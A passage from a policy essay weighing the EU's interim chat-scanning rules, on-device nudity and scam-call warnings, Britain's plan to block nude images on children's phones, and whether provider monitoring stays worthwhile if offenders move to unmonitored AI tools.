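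The European Parliament voted against another extension in March 2026, and the exemption lapsed. Bertuzzi and Genovese (2026) report in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* that Parliament's president brought it back at the request of the main centre-right group. In July, Parliament approved a version that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and runs until 3 April 2028. Member states accepted it on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

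The text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), permits scanning but doesn't require it. Companies may match known images, look for new ones, and search for signs of grooming. The conditions are fairly strict:

- Software that scans text may detect patterns that point to abuse, but must not be able to work out what a conversation is about.
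- A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it.
- The company may keep the data for at most 12 months after identifying a suspected case.
- It must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology it uses.

The first of those publications are due in early 2027, and they could supply the kind of error rates that AI providers seldom release.

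The exemption has no effect on most of the harm described so far. It covers only child sexual abuse, so a company can't rely on it to look for a man stalking an adult. It excludes audio, so it doesn't cover a phone call in a cloned voice. It also applies to messages between people, which probably leaves out a conversation with a chatbot.

Negotiators are still working on a permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that they have provisionally excluded encrypted messages from that too. Reuter wrote on 2 December in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) that the talks were supposed to end on 8 December but that the two sides still disagreed on important points.

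What companies may search for matters a great deal for one-to-one harm. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a digest of official and leaked documents, reports that at least nine member states want companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament's negotiators would allow searches only for known images. The negotiators also want each search to target particular users, and *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) adds that they want a judge to approve it first. Under Parliament's version, a scan could find a picture that thousands of people have traded, but not a new fake made to use against one boy or a threat that contains no picture.

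### The case for scanning and the case against

CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, argues that voluntary scanning helps identify victims, supports investigations and stops images from spreading further. It also reports that the IWF considers matching known images effective and protective of privacy. A coalition of children's groups wants a permanent legal basis that includes grooming. Its best argument is probably that some children never tell anyone. A rule that requires a named suspect before scanning won't help a boy who is too ashamed to speak to his parents, because he can't complain to a judge either.

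Spain's representative made a weaker argument, pointing out that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Most TikTok videos are public, so this is a good reason to moderate TikTok but not to scan private messages.

Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Cryptographers have objected most strongly to client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it and reports a match. In a 2021 paper that the digest summarises, a group of cryptographers concluded that this amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. The July exemption seems to rule out client-side scanning, because it excludes messages to which encryption "is, has been or will be applied".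 France complained that this wording is very broad.

Victims need private messages as well. The Global Encryption Coalition argues in its *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* that the original plan to force companies to scan messages would have made communication less secure for everyone, including young people and survivors of abuse. A woman planning to leave a violent husband, for example, has reason to want messages that nobody can intercept.

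Supporters of scanning can reply that matching fingerprints of known images reveals almost nothing about her. That is a good reply for known images on unencrypted services. It is much weaker for the searches that could find one-to-one harm, those for grooming and new images, because a classifier has to judge the content and will sometimes be wrong.

The need for a named suspect is also less of an obstacle when the harm is aimed at one person. The child in a picture traded by thousands of strangers may not know they exist, but a stalker's victim usually knows that somebody is threatening her, and often who. If she reports him, police have a suspect, and she can show them the decrypted messages on her own phone. Among public reports of sextortion whose source NCMEC knew, 94% came from the victim or a parent. Targeted searches would therefore suit many one-to-one cases, though not that of the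 boy who stays silent.

### Checks on the victim's own phone

A phone can examine a message after decrypting it, so encryption doesn't get in the way. For a nude picture sent to a child, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The picture arrives and the messaging app decrypts it.
2. A small model on the phone scores how likely it is to show nudity.
3. If the score is high enough, the phone blurs the picture and shows a warning.
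4. The child decides whether to look or, in a stricter design, the phone refuses to show it.
5. The phone sends nothing to the company, which never learns that the picture existed.

The same check can run before the child sends a picture. Apple's Communication Safety already warns users with child accounts about nudity in Messages, AirDrop and FaceTime, according to *Starmer tells Apple and Google to ban nude images on children's phones*.

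A scam-call warning can apply the same idea to speech. The phone transcribes the conversation, and a local model looks for a suspicious pattern, such as a caller who claims to be from the bank and wants the customer to move money. The phone beeps or shows a message while the victim is still on the line. This could help against voice cloning because the model doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real. The fake 2 a.m. call for bail money described earlier would fit a suspicious pattern even if the voice were convincing.

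Nudity is easier to detect than a scam call because it is visible in a single picture. Whether a call is a scam depends on who the caller really is, which the phone can't determine from the audio. A fraudster can also tell the victim beforehand that her phone will show a warning and that she should ignore it.

There are few reliable public figures on how well either warning works, and the two would need different tests. For nudity, a researcher could count the nude pictures a filter misses and the innocent ones it blocks. For calls, a test would also have to measure how victims respond, because a correct warning doesn't help if the victim stays on the line. A phone company could turn the warnings on for a random half of the customers who agree to take part, then compare how much money each half loses.

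False alarms do much less harm on a phone than at a provider. Suppose that a child's phone handles 10,000 pictures, one of which is nude, and that the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag about ten innocent pictures, such as photos of a swimming lesson, and the child won't be able to see them immediately. A similar error rate at an AI provider could expose ten people's conversations to a stranger.

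### Britain's plan to block nude images

The British government wants phones to block nude pictures for children instead of only warning about them. In June 2026 it gave Apple and Google three months to do this across the whole device. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, it complained that existing detection doesn't cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that in September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament the companies had made progress but not enough, and promised a law without giving a date.

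DCMS, the responsible department, sets out the principles in its announcement *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). It must be "impossible" for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image. The phone's filter must be on by default, and only adults who prove their age may use the phone without it. The government will reconsider whether it needs a law if the companies do all this themselves.

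No classifier can make it impossible for a child to take a nude picture. If a filter misses 2% of nude pictures and each attempt is independent, a child who tries to take ten has about an 18% chance of getting at least one through. Such a filter would still be a large improvement, but the law will need to state an acceptable error rate, or companies will be in breach from the first day.

The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime in Britain, supports the plan because it could stop some abuse before it begins. The government also cites an IWF finding that 91% of reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024 included material that children had made of themselves. This suggests a camera block could prevent much of this material, although some children would find another device.

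AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) argues that Apple's tools are already robust and that a new version of its software extends them. Privacy experts object that the UK's plan means scanning on the device. Blurring a picture on a phone is very different from reporting it to the police, but a software update could add reporting. A law could reduce that risk by prohibiting reporting and letting outside researchers inspect the filter. Adults would still have to give somebody more personal data to prove their age before they could use their own cameras freely.

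For sextortion, the benefit depends on whether the offender needs a real picture. If he does, a camera that blocks nude photos stops the crime. The block doesn't help if he makes a fake from the victim's profile photo. Blurring the fake when it arrives won't help much either, because the victim will still know that the offender has it. Blurring could even make it harder for the victim to submit the image's hash to Take It Down.

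However, the blackmailer's main threat is to send the picture to the boy's classmates, and their phones would block it too. If most of his classmates couldn't open it, the boy would have less reason to pay. His parents' phones would still show it, and so would any device without the filter.

None of this helps an adult who receives written threats. Her phone could in principle warn her about them, but she already knows they are threats.

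### Is monitoring worth it if offenders can leave?

If offenders can move to services that nobody monitors, the people who stay give up some privacy for a smaller benefit. The earlier example of 12,000 offenders among 1.2 billion users shows how much smaller, assuming that the detector, review costs and value of harm averted stay the same and that offenders who leave do just as much harm elsewhere.

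| Share of offenders who leave | Weekly benefit per user, after review costs |
|---|---|
| None | 47 cents |
| Half | 23 cents |
| 90% | 4 cents |
| 99% | Slightly below zero |

Monitoring isn't worth doing if the average user would pay more than 47 cents a week to avoid it, even if every offender stays. If 90% of offenders leave, the limit falls to about four cents, and many people would probably value a private conversation at more than that. The amounts are invented, but offenders leaving would have a similar effect with other numbers.

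Nobody has measured what share of offenders leave monitored services for models nobody monitors. Many clearly stay. Darren Zhou described his plans to ChatGPT for weeks, and scam networks have run their daily work through it. Such cases come to light because the service was monitored, so they can't show how many others left. Cybercrime forum members' disappointment with chatbots sold for crime suggests that offenders who leave get worse tools, though the gap has probably narrowed as models that anyone can download have improved.

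Organised criminals also seem more likely than people acting alone to leave monitored services. A sextortion gang learns which apps report to the authorities and changes its script. A jealous ex-husband may use the chatbot he already has for work, and he is the kind of offender that safeguards against mass harm are most likely to miss. Strahler is a counterexample, since he acted alone and tried dozens of tools.

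On this evidence, some monitoring is justified even if most determined offenders leave. Refusing to make nude images from uploaded photos, checking finished pictures and investigating victims' reports intrude little on other people's privacy. Summarising every user's conversations in case a pattern appears is much harder to justify. A provider should summarise a user's conversations only after a specific warning sign, unless it can show that enough offenders stay to justify summarising everyone's.

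Police could supply much of the missing evidence. When they search an offender's phone or computer, they could record which AI tools he used, whether each tool kept logs, and whether he had switched to it after another tool refused his request.
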